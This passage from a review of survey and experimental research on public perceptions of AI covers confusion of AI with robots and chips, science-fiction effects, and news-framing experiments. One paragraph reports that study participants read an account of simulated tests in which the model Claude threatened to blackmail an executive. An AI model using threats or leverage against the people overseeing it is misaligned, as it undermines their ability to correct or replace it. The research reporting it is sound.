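| Facebook photo tagging | 36% | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Google Translate | 29% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
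| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% | 65% | 49% | 58% |

If people treated the four terms as synonyms, each row would show about the same number four times. For nine of the ten products the numbers differ by more than chance would explain. Social robots are the exception. (One sentence in the statistical appendix, *Appendix C*, can be read as saying that respondents saw all four technologies in nearly every product. The results beneath it show that they told the terms apart.)

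However, the test covers all four terms at once, and for some products mainly automation stands out. The AI and robotics columns are the relevant ones for judging whether people conflate the two. With about 490 people in each group, a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance. AI leads robotics by 9 to 20 points for the six products with no moving parts, while robotics leads by 28 points for industrial robots. The gaps for social robots, driverless cars and drones are four points or less.

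People separated AI from robotics when the product was clearly software or clearly a factory machine. They gave similar answers for machines that move about and make decisions, which is reasonable because such machines use both. It is more telling that 45% said virtual assistants use robotics, since Siri has a voice but no body. Perhaps an assistant that talks back seems more like a robot than Google Translate does.

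Some of these ticks, and many of the blanks, reflect carelessness. In the robotics group, 38% failed to tick "social robots" and 32% failed to tick "industrial robots", although both names contain the word "robots". Zhang and Dafoe found that people who finished the survey unusually fast or slowly left more of these boxes empty. Inattention tends to make the columns look more alike, so attentive people probably drew sharper distinctions than the table shows.

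### Does the word change the opinion?

People can distinguish AI from robots and still want the same rules for both. Zhang and Dafoe tested this with a second random assignment, in which respondents read either that "AI and robots are technologies that require careful management" or the same statement about AI alone or robots alone. Agreement was 82% for AI and robots together, 84% for AI and 82% for robots, differences that could easily be due to chance.

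This result is consistent with people seeing AI and robots as one thing, but it is equally consistent with people having clear, separate ideas of a chatbot and a factory robot and wanting both managed carefully. The statement is also easy to agree with, since hardly anyone favors careless management. More than four in five people agreed with every version, which left little room for the wording to raise the figure. A question about a particular rule, such as a ban on selling something to China, might have shown a difference. The experiment did not mention chips.

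Wording sometimes changes policy views in other fields. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who thought of crime as a "virus" infecting a city preferred rehabilitation to punishment, compared with people who thought of it as a "beast". In their own data, people's metaphors for AI helped predict how much they trusted it. Age, sex, race and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors, along with scores for how human-like, warm and competent each one was, raised this to 21%. The strongest single predictors included comparing AI to a god, a brain or a thief, but not to a robot. This is a correlation, and low trust in AI isn't the same as fear of it, but the result gives little reason to think that picturing AI as a robot is what makes people wary.

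Cave and colleagues' survey provides similar evidence. After collecting the descriptions, they gave everyone a definition of AI as computer systems and asked about eight possible futures. One was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". On a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, 45% chose one of the three points nearest the concerned end, although neither the definition nor the statement mentioned robots. Some of these people may have pictured robots anyway. A comparison between those who had written about robots and those who hadn't would have been more useful, but the results do not include one.

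### What people think a chatbot does

Chatbots may have become the most familiar form of AI, but people who know them well may not know how they work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about how they think AI works and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzes the answers.

When the pollsters asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents chose writing and answering questions with text, and 5% said that they control robots. The other wrong answers, that chatbots mainly play video games or manage spreadsheets, drew similar shares (5% and 4%), so even the people who chose robots may have been guessing. Few Americans, then, confuse a chatbot with a robot, but they could still think of robots when a pollster says "AI" without mentioning chatbots.

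They knew much less about the inside. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly said that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. On what a chatbot does when someone asks it something, the answers were:

- looking up the exact answer in a database, 45%;
- guessing which words should come next from patterns it learned, 28%;
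- following a script of prewritten responses, 21%;
- passing on an answer written by a human in the background, 6%.

Mishra counts only the second as correct. That is a little strict, because many chatbots can now search the web, and some people who chose the database may have been describing what they see on the screen. But a model doesn't store its training text as a list of answers, and a chatbot can reply with web search turned off. Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people this, since 27% of regular users chose the guessing answer, about the same as in the whole sample.

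These mistakes probably matter more for hardware policy than picturing AI as robots does. A compute threshold makes sense because training takes an enormous amount of calculation. Someone who thinks programmers write the rules would expect a developer to be limited by its number of programmers, and would see little point in counting operations. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up answers might want to regulate what goes into the database. The effect on policy views is a guess, since either person could support limits on computing power for other reasons, and the Searchlight questions that Mishra analyzed do not cover hardware rules.

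### What people know about chips

No published survey appears to test what the public knows about AI chips. The closest ones measure whether people feel familiar with chips in general or recognize a name.

In June 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,022 American adults how familiar they were with several technologies. Smeltz and El Baz report in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* that 64% said they were at least somewhat familiar with AI, 43% with cryptocurrency and 35% with semiconductor chips.

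Being more familiar with AI did not mean being more familiar with chips. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults in the sample, 76% said they were familiar with AI, compared with 47% of baby boomers. But 29% of Generation Z and 34% of baby boomers said they were familiar with chips, a difference that could be due to chance. Familiarity with chips differed more by education, at 46% among people with a bachelor's degree and 24% among those with only a high school diploma.

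Respondents rated their own knowledge, and the question covered all semiconductor chips, including those in phones, cars and washing machines. Someone could honestly claim to know what a chip is without knowing that training an AI model takes thousands of them.

People who said they knew about chips were also more likely to have an opinion on advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Only 7% couldn't say whether they were excited or concerned, compared with 19% of the whole sample. More of them were mainly excited (43% compared with 29%), but about half were mainly concerned, the same as in the whole sample. This group is better educated than average, which may explain the pattern.

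Recognition of companies shows a similar gap between software and hardware. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies on a list they had heard of. Of these voters, 74% had heard of OpenAI and 54% had heard of Nvidia. Men were about 25 points more likely than women to have heard of Nvidia, while the gap for OpenAI was under nine points. The researchers included an invented company, Moros, and only 1.8% claimed to know it, so most of the recognition is probably real. Recognition of Nvidia may have little to do with AI policy, though, because the company also makes graphics cards for video games and its share price is often in the news. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask where people had heard of it.

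Laws about chips are even less familiar. The CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. It got a lot of publicity for an industrial subsidy, but Foreign Policy in Diverse Society's *CHIPS Act Report* found that only a minority of respondents had heard at least "some" about it.

The claim that people mix up chips, software and robots is partly an inference. Direct evidence on software and robots shows some confusion, such as associating Siri with robotics, but also a fair ability to tell the two apart. The evidence on chips shows only that people rarely mention them and often feel they know little about them, not that they confuse them with something else. A person who never thinks about chips has no wrong idea for a pollster to correct, and might understand a chip rule well enough after two sentences of explanation.

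Researchers could directly test whether people distinguish AI models from chips with a simple question. They could ask respondents whether people in a country that can no longer buy American chips could still use a model they had already downloaded. Respondents who think of the chip and the model as one thing would tend to say no, although the model would still run on any suitable chips already in the country.

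### Why people might mix them up

Cave and colleagues suggest that so many people mentioned robots because the fields of AI and robotics overlap and because films usually give AI a body. The fields do overlap, which fits the answers about drones and driverless cars, and the content analyses support the point about films. It is less clear whether films led people to mention robots. Only 14 of the 622 British respondents mentioned fiction, and the works they named were all films or television series, with Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* named six times and *The Terminator* twice. Films could have influenced many more respondents, since people don't always know where a mental picture came from, but these 14 answers aren't enough to show that.

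Pew's 8% figure is no better as a measure of films, because it combines robots with science fiction. Some of those people may have had a household machine in mind, such as a Roomba, which is both a robot and AI. Later in the same survey, Pew's interviewers asked about vacuum cleaners that use AI to find their way around a room and gave the Roomba as an example.

Everyday experience explains more of the pattern, since people tend to name what they have used or heard about. The share of Americans who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, and chatbots are now what most often comes to mind. The age difference in YouGov's poll also fits this explanation if younger adults were quicker to try text tools, though exposure to older films could account for it too. Experience would also explain why people rarely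 mention chips. Almost nobody has knowingly touched an AI chip, and someone who types a question into a phone sees no sign of the data center that processes it. This explanation doesn't come from an experiment, but it accounts for several results, and the surveys on chips are consistent with one another.

Another explanation is that "AI" can mean a product, the company that sells it, the model inside, or a field of research. When Cheng and colleagues asked people which AI tools they knew, their list included both Claude and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Welcome to the Brave New World* also supports this explanation, since people described AI differently depending on whether the subject was work or daily life. Experts also use the word in different ways. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes a gap between the definitions used in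 policy and those used in practice, and warns that it may lead regulators to worry about future technologies and neglect ones already in use.

An ambiguous word doesn't necessarily confuse people, though. "Newspaper" can mean a company, its journalism or a bundle of paper, and this rarely causes problems. No study described here has tested whether the ambiguity of "AI" leads anyone to misjudge a rule. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from around the world, notes that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as human-like, which more precise words might not change.

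Some survey designs make it harder to tell what people think AI is. In a 2017 survey for the European Union, 88% of Europeans agreed that "robots and artificial intelligence" require careful management, but the question covered both, so the result doesn't show which they had in mind. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), researchers showed 200 Americans pictures of chatbots and robots before asking any questions, so that everyone would have the same things in mind. They warn that the answers are not people's unprompted ideas.

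Poll questions clearly combine these subjects, but there is much less evidence that this confuses anyone, and the combined wording made no difference in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment. The more likely harm is that it hides distinctions people would have made. The Chicago Council asked whether there was enough regulation of advanced technologies "like AI and quantum computing", and 44% said there was not, although 79% of the sample were unfamiliar with quantum computing. The AI Policy Institute similarly described one bill as covering "advanced AI chip and technology exports", so a voter who wants to stop the sale of chips and one who wants to stop the spread of software would both have said yes.

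## Does watching science fiction change views of AI risk?

Films may influence people's views of AI even when people don't mention films in describing it. Some researchers look for that influence by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with those who watch little. Others randomly choose who sees a film, a picture or a reminder of one. All of these studies test whether portrayals of AI affect beliefs about it, and two of the experiments also included questions about policy.

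### Viewers who want more AI

In a national survey in March 2020, 67% of Americans who frequently watched science fiction thought the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who didn't watch any, according to the University of Delaware, whose researchers designed the survey. Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would benefit society than harm it. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if menacing films made their audiences wary of AI.

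A liking for technology could explain the gap. In the same survey, 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't, also a 12-point gap. People who like technology may be more likely both to use voice assistants and to watch science fiction.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the same survey in more detail. The 1,936 respondents came from a nationally representative panel. The researchers scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it. They estimated how support varied with science fiction viewing among people who were alike in education, politics, religion, deference to scientists, reliance on technology, interest in technology news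 and several other respects.

In this comparison, the viewers' enthusiasm nearly disappeared. Respondents had four options for how often they watched science fiction, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up went with 0.04 points more support, which could easily be chance and adds up to only 0.12 points between the lowest and highest options. But the adjustment may remove too much. If science fiction makes some people curious about technology, and they then start reading technology news and warm to AI, the change would be counted as an effect of the news.

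Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later and found no clear sign that frequent viewers had changed their minds more than others. After adjusting for people's views in March, each step up in viewing frequency was associated with 0.02 points more support for AI in the autumn, with a margin of error from roughly −0.04 to +0.08. At the low end of that range, support among the most frequent viewers would have fallen by about 0.12 points relative to the least frequent.

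That rules out a large change over six months, but it is a poor test of cultivation. A fifty-year-old who has watched science fiction since childhood would have absorbed most of its influence long before March 2020, and the analysis excludes what people already believed by then.

### Talking about technology and following the news

Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, Brewer and colleagues' model predicted a later score of 2.89 for frequent viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among frequent viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with people they knew and 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suggest that mostly favorable news coverage leads fans to discount menacing portrayals, whereas people dwell on those portrayals in conversation because they are more dramatic.

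These two patterns pull in opposite directions, and many people have both habits. The published coefficients show what happens when someone does. Each step of viewing adds 0.02 points of support by itself, adds another 0.06 for each step of following the news, and subtracts 0.09 for each step of talking. For a person at the top of both scales (3), each step of viewing changes support by:

0.02 + (0.06 × 3) − (0.09 × 3) = −0.07 points.

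The most frequent viewers in this group would therefore score about 0.2 points below the least frequent. For a person with average habits, the same calculation gives about 0.01, which is practically nothing. All three combinations the researchers tested added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in later attitudes that the model explained.

Answers to an open question are more informative about *The Terminator*. Before the policy questions, respondents wrote down the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI, and 11% mentioned science fiction. Robots appeared in 29% of answers, far more than in Pew's 2026 survey, which used similar wording. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction, and the odds rose by about a third with each step up in viewing frequency. This figure is based on the article's coefficient of 0.28, which corresponds to an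 odds ratio of 1.3, although the text gives the ratio as 10.02.

Frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as out of control or catastrophic. People who did describe it that way scored 0.26 points lower on support. People who mentioned a film scored about the same as everyone else, so mentioning one evidently doesn't mean that a person fears AI.

Frequent viewers may be open to new technology in general, including technology that looks terrifying on screen. The series *Black Mirror* has shown a digital copy of a person being electrocuted repeatedly. Yet in an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, each one-step increase in viewing, on a similar scale, was associated with 0.31 points more support, out of 4, for developing ways to upload human minds to computers. For making other planets habitable, the increase was 0.16 points, nearly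 all of it statistically accounted for by how immersed viewers felt. Hardly anyone picks a film because of a prior opinion on mind uploading, so the opinion probably didn't cause the viewing. But the survey didn't measure general enthusiasm for technology, which could explain both the viewing and the support.

### Finding screen AI realistic

Whether people find AI on screen realistic may matter more than how much of it they watch. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about AI and about whether entertainment media show it realistically. The researchers conclude that people who find screen AI realistic are more likely to see AI as an emotional partner or an "apocalyptic robot" than as a threat to jobs or a means of surveillance.

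The counts they publish don't quite support that. Converted into percentages, they look like this:

| Belief about AI | People who find screen AI realistic | People who find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
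| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

(The rows on relationships and optimism leave out people who gave a neutral answer.)

People who found screen AI realistic were more than twice as likely to say AI could replace jobs as to say it could take over the world. They were less likely than those who found it unrealistic to mention jobs and surveillance, and only slightly more likely, by five points, to mention a takeover. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a five-point gap about one time in five. Nader and colleagues report a much stronger result (p = 0.005), perhaps because their test also included people unsure about realism, roughly half the sample.

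The firmer results concern relationships and optimism. People who thought on-screen AI was realistic were about 2.7 times as likely as others to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI, which is a large difference. Nader and colleagues describe them as nearly four times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The difference may reflect which films people had in mind. Of those who rated *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, 54% called its AI realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films. For *Terminator*, 35% called the portrayal of AI negative and 40% called it mixed, possibly because a Terminator protects the hero in the second film.

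Someone who already thinks AI could seize power will find *The Terminator* more plausible, so the belief about AI may well come before the judgment that the film is realistic. Nader and colleagues also asked people where they got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than the rest to believe that AI could take over the world.

### Why comparing viewers is difficult

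Researchers could adjust for enthusiasm about technology if they measured it well, but rough measures of viewing would still be a problem. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on broad self-reports. A daily viewer of *Star Trek*, whose android Data is a loyal officer, would give the same answer to their question as a daily viewer of *Westworld*. The question also covers current habits, so someone who saw every *Terminator* film in the 1990s and has since lost interest counts as a non-viewer. Such errors usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

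Non-viewers may also have absorbed the stories. Vicsek and Pinter found that 45 of their 60 Hungarian students didn't like science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven still referred to it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Comparing viewers of science fiction with non-viewers measures the influence of watching, which may be much smaller than the influence of a story that almost everyone knows. Suppose that knowing the story of the machine uprising raises a person's worry about AI by 0.3 standard deviations. If every frequent viewer knows the story, and so do 90% of non-viewers, the average worry of the two groups will differ by only 0.03 standard deviations. A survey of 1,936 people could not detect that difference, even though the story would have made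 almost the whole population more worried.

### "Killer robots" and autonomous weapons

Random assignment avoids self-selection. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used it to study views of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to scare the public.

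As they explain on the website Good Authority, Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked which hit films and series from a list people had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, as a prime, and the other half answered them afterwards.

Neither the label nor the prime significantly affected opinion in the sample as a whole. However, people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Only the most devoted viewers were even more opposed when the film questions came first.

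Heavy viewers chose their own films, so their greater opposition could have the same sort of explanation as the Delaware figures. The extra opposition among primed heavy viewers is better evidence that thinking about the films affected their answers, because the order of the questions was random. But the researchers' summary doesn't say how large the effect was, and a result that appears in only one part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears throughout. A replication by another team would make the result more convincing.

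This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Delaware survey, in which frequent viewers were more favorable to AI, because the questions were about different things. A fan could easily want a smarter phone and still oppose armed robots. The films are also most specific about autonomous weapons, such as the Terminator.

An earlier test by Carpenter also found that the label had no effect. Support for a campaign against these weapons was the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it as a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons themselves rather than the name, and that the name has had more influence on media coverage. In the later experiment, too, few people gave science fiction as a reason for their views, and most raised moral or tactical objections. Alternatively, the label may have had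 no effect because the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" already makes people think of the Terminator.

### Skynet, Siri and a sentence of text

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested pictures and text together in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. They ran the experiment inside the March 2020 survey, on the same 1,936 people whose viewing habits Brewer and colleagues later analyzed. The press article, the panel study and this experiment all depend on one sample, so they confirm each other less than three separate surveys would.

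Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four texts:

- no further text;
- a "social progress" sentence, that some say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems;
- a "Pandora's box" sentence, that some say AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity";
- both sentences.

They also assigned each participant to see either no pictures or one of three sets: an Amazon Echo and the Siri logo; two friendly-looking real robots; or a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Participants then answered the three questions about developing, funding and banning AI.

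Average support, again on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who read only the progress sentence, 2.55 among those who read both, 2.50 among those who read neither and 2.41 among those who read only the danger sentence. Only the difference between the progress and danger groups was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Reading that AI might end humanity didn't reliably lower support compared with reading neither sentence.

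The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.18 standard deviations between two sets of pictures. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

Pictures did make some difference in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the progress sentence with the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the danger sentence with Skynet and Ultron. This gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect of the pictures, because the text also differed and these were the most extreme of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Still, the results suggest that a picture of a menacing robot has more influence beside menacing text, so a *Terminator* picture may matter more above an article on AI risk than above a cheerful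 article about a new phone.

Bingaman and colleagues measured opinions within minutes and note that they don't know how long the effect lasts. The second round of interviews repeated the same three questions six months later, so it could have been used to find out, but the article on the panel reports no such test.

### Trials with whole films and stories

A sentence and two pictures are a weak substitute for a film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch all of either *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions right afterwards and again about two weeks later.

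Those who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what care robots do, by 1.00 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost the same after two weeks (0.97). This result is not very surprising, because one item asked whether they could name chores a robot might help elderly people with, and they had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot did such chores.

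The film did not significantly change the students' willingness to use a care robot. The estimated increase was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 after two weeks, but with so few students the true effect could range from a moderate decrease to a fairly large increase. Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect route, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of robots, those with a clearer idea felt more at ease with them, and those who felt at ease were more willing to use them. Only the first step rests on random assignment. The other two are correlations among the students' answers, so they have the same weakness as the surveys.

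More recent work has used shorter material. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* reports that after people watched videos and read short stories about humanlike service robots, their negative attitudes toward robots fell by a moderate amount (0.41 standard deviations) and they felt closer to the robots (by 0.84 standard deviations). But results from stories about helpful robots don't show how stories about hostile robots affect attitudes, and participants who had just watched a friendly robot could easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for.

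There is good evidence from outside AI that dark fiction can change political views. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce trust in politics, though many people would have predicted that they would. A film about a rogue AI could similarly leave fear of AI unchanged but affect something else, such as people's trust in the companies that build it.

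None of these researchers showed people a full-length film about a hostile AI and then measured how dangerous they thought AI was.

### Imagining a disaster and expecting one

Films may affect what people can picture more than what they think will happen. The political scientist Drezner points out in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge an unfamiliar danger by the examples that come to mind most easily. There are few historical examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so experts and the public both draw on films.

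In interviews, Vicsek and Pinter first asked 60 students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and later asked what they actually expected. The bad futures were vivid and often came from films, while the good ones were short and vague, and many amounted to robots doing the housework. Most students thought the films exaggerated a real problem. Two of the 60 called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Many thought that anything like a machine uprising was 100 to 200 years away.

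This could explain why mentioning a film predicted so little in the American survey. Someone who can picture Skynet in detail but thinks it irrelevant to any decision this century has no reason to want limits on chips now. A few students had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss genuine concerns about AI because the concerns sound like a film plot. Piper has a similar worry about the *Terminator* comparison.

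Half of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and half after. The later students relied less on films and more on their own use of AI. Some thought fluent chatbots made the films more plausible, while others thought they made the films look silly. The American surveys and experiments on AI and autonomous weapons all date from 2020 or earlier, when many people had no experience of AI to compare with what they had seen on screen. The influence of films could be weaker now, or the "rogue" AI incidents of summer 2026 could have revived it.

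### Hardware and decades of exposure

None of these studies measured views on AI hardware. Researchers asked about developing AI, funding research, banning AI, autonomous weapons and care robots, but not about chip exports, compute thresholds or data centers. Autonomous weapons are physical objects, as chips are, but a treaty would restrict them because of their purpose, whereas an AI chip can run a weapon or a translation service. Banning AI altogether would presumably restrict chips too, but Bingaman and colleagues averaged answers to that question with answers to two others, so their results don't show whether Skynet increased support for a ban.

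Stories might influence views of AI hardware rules more than views of AI in general, because fewer people have made up their minds about hardware rules. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants used an AI system to develop personal stories about how a distant policy risk might affect them. Feeling closer to the risk was associated with a change in attitudes that was about 50% larger for satellites than for science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. The researchers suggest that views on satellites were less settled. Views on chip tracking are probably even less settled. However, the comparison covers only two subjects, and participants were not assigned to feel close to a risk, so that feeling may not have caused the change in attitudes.

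A short prime is poor evidence about the effects of decades of exposure, and not only because it is short. Young and Carpenter reminded half their sample of science fiction, but the other half had grown up with the same films. The experiment therefore compared people who had been thinking about *The Terminator* a minute earlier with people who had known about it for years. Researchers would find that the prime made no difference whether films had never influenced anyone or had influenced nearly everyone by adulthood.

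## Experiments with news stories and risk messages

An article takes minutes to read, so researchers can randomly assign articles to thousands of people, which is much harder with films. These experiments show that alarming articles make people more worried about AI, at least for the rest of the session. There is less evidence that this worry leads to support for regulation, and none of the experiments reports views on chip exports or compute thresholds.

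The researchers measured four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Concern is how harmful or dangerous a person thinks AI is.
- The ranking of risks is the order in which a person puts dangers such as job losses and extinction.
- Support for regulation means wanting a government to do something.
- Willingness to act means being ready to do something personally, such as signing a petition.

A news story can change a reader's level of worry, priorities, policy support or behavior without changing the others. Someone may finish an article more worried about extinction but still care more about their job, or support a new law without doing anything to help pass it.

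### Human-like wording

Reporters often write that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics say this language makes people overestimate AI and fear it for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 American adults recruited on Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles.

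Of the 815 people, 718 read explanatory articles that took no side on AI. Roughly half of them read about language models, and the rest about recommendation systems like Netflix's. The researchers edited each text into two versions, so some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and others that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The remaining 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

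Participants had to answer three multiple-choice questions after each article without looking back at the text. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right. Someone guessing among four options would pass about once in 750 attempts, so nearly everyone who remained had read the articles. This rule excluded 63 of the 400 people who read about language models, 19 of the 400 who read about recommendation systems, and three of the 100 who read about catastrophic risk. Excluding people after they have read different texts can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, because a harder test leaves a more careful group, but the risk group lost too few people for this to matter much.

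The table gives the average changes for five outcomes, calculated from the published means. The first three use five-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of human-like wording | Change among the 718 readers of explanatory articles | Change among the 97 readers of articles on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.03 | +0.18 | −0.32 |
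| Humans may lose control of AI | +0.03 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| AI will or should replace people (share of answers, 0 to 1) | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rank of the AI itself in blame for harm (1 is most to blame, 3 least) | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.07 |

The human-like wording made almost no difference. The researchers tested for an effect using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 in favor of no effect means the answers were eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of roughly the size the researchers considered meaningful. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect was between 3.8 and 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will teach as well as human teachers.

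This conclusion depends on the size of effect the researchers considered meaningful, about half a point on a five-point scale. When they assumed effects half that size, the number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment could therefore have missed a shift of a tenth of a point, which might matter if people read the same kind of wording every day for years.

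### The 97 readers of frightening articles

The articles' topic mattered far more than how they described AI. The risk group read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an account by the AI company Anthropic of simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower. This change was moderate, but the evidence for it was extremely strong (Bayes factor 147,324). Their faith in safety testing also fell, by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37).

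Hou and colleagues compared this group only with itself, before and after reading. That works for the question about society, which was the same both times, but the statements about losing control changed. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept, and the researchers classed the risk group's small fall as inconclusive.

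The other 718 people judged the same statements, so they make a better comparison. Their agreement fell by 0.55 points, while the risk group's fell by only 0.14, which suggests that the frightening articles raised fear of losing control by about 0.4 points. The exact size is uncertain because the explanatory articles may also have had effects. The gap is about 0.2 points compared with people who read about language models and 0.6 compared with those who read about recommendation systems. The same kind of comparison raises the estimates of the other two effects to about half a point each.

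The risk group's average answers about AI replacing doctors, teachers, experts and human company stayed the same. The share expecting AI to put human experts out of work rose by nine points, but the evidence for that change was inconclusive. There is also no good evidence that the articles led people to write about AI in more human terms. The researchers call the evidence for this effect strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, is below their own threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

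A group of 97 is large enough to detect a shift of this size. But the result can't show which part of the reading caused the shift, because everyone in the group read about Hinton, the blackmail and the ways an AI might seize power. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. The whole study took them 38 minutes on average, so most would have remembered their first answer about AI's effect on society.

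### News about factory robots

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed 1,151 people in Germany one of six short, invented news items about robots that work beside people in factories. Each item had a headline, the same picture and three to five sentences on safety, jobs or workers' autonomy. In one pair, serious injuries would fall by 30% in one item and rise by 30% in the other.

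Readers of the positive items gave the robots' safety an average rating of 61.4 out of 100, compared with 55.8 among readers of the negative items, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. (The article labels these scores "perceived risks", but a higher score must mean less risk.) The gaps for the robots' benefits and overall value were smaller, at 2.0 and 3.2 points. Readers clearly noticed the slant, because their ratings of how positive or negative the news items were differed enormously, but it had little effect on their own views of the robots.

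A reader who learns that injuries will rise by 30% has a good reason to think the robots are less safe. The shift may therefore be a response to the information rather than to its presentation. The same problem affects most experiments with whole articles, since articles with opposite slants also contain different facts. Hou and colleagues largely avoided it in their test of wording by keeping the facts the same, and opinions hardly moved.

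Brauner and colleagues asked about working beside a factory robot and didn't ask what governments should do about it. Their experiment therefore isn't necessarily closer to chip policy than the others, even though a robot is hardware.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to stories about extinction because these stories do raise concern. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes this line and responds to it. These critics argue that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so stories about extinction leave less for dealing with biased software, deepfakes and misinformation. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative danger than the harm their products already do.

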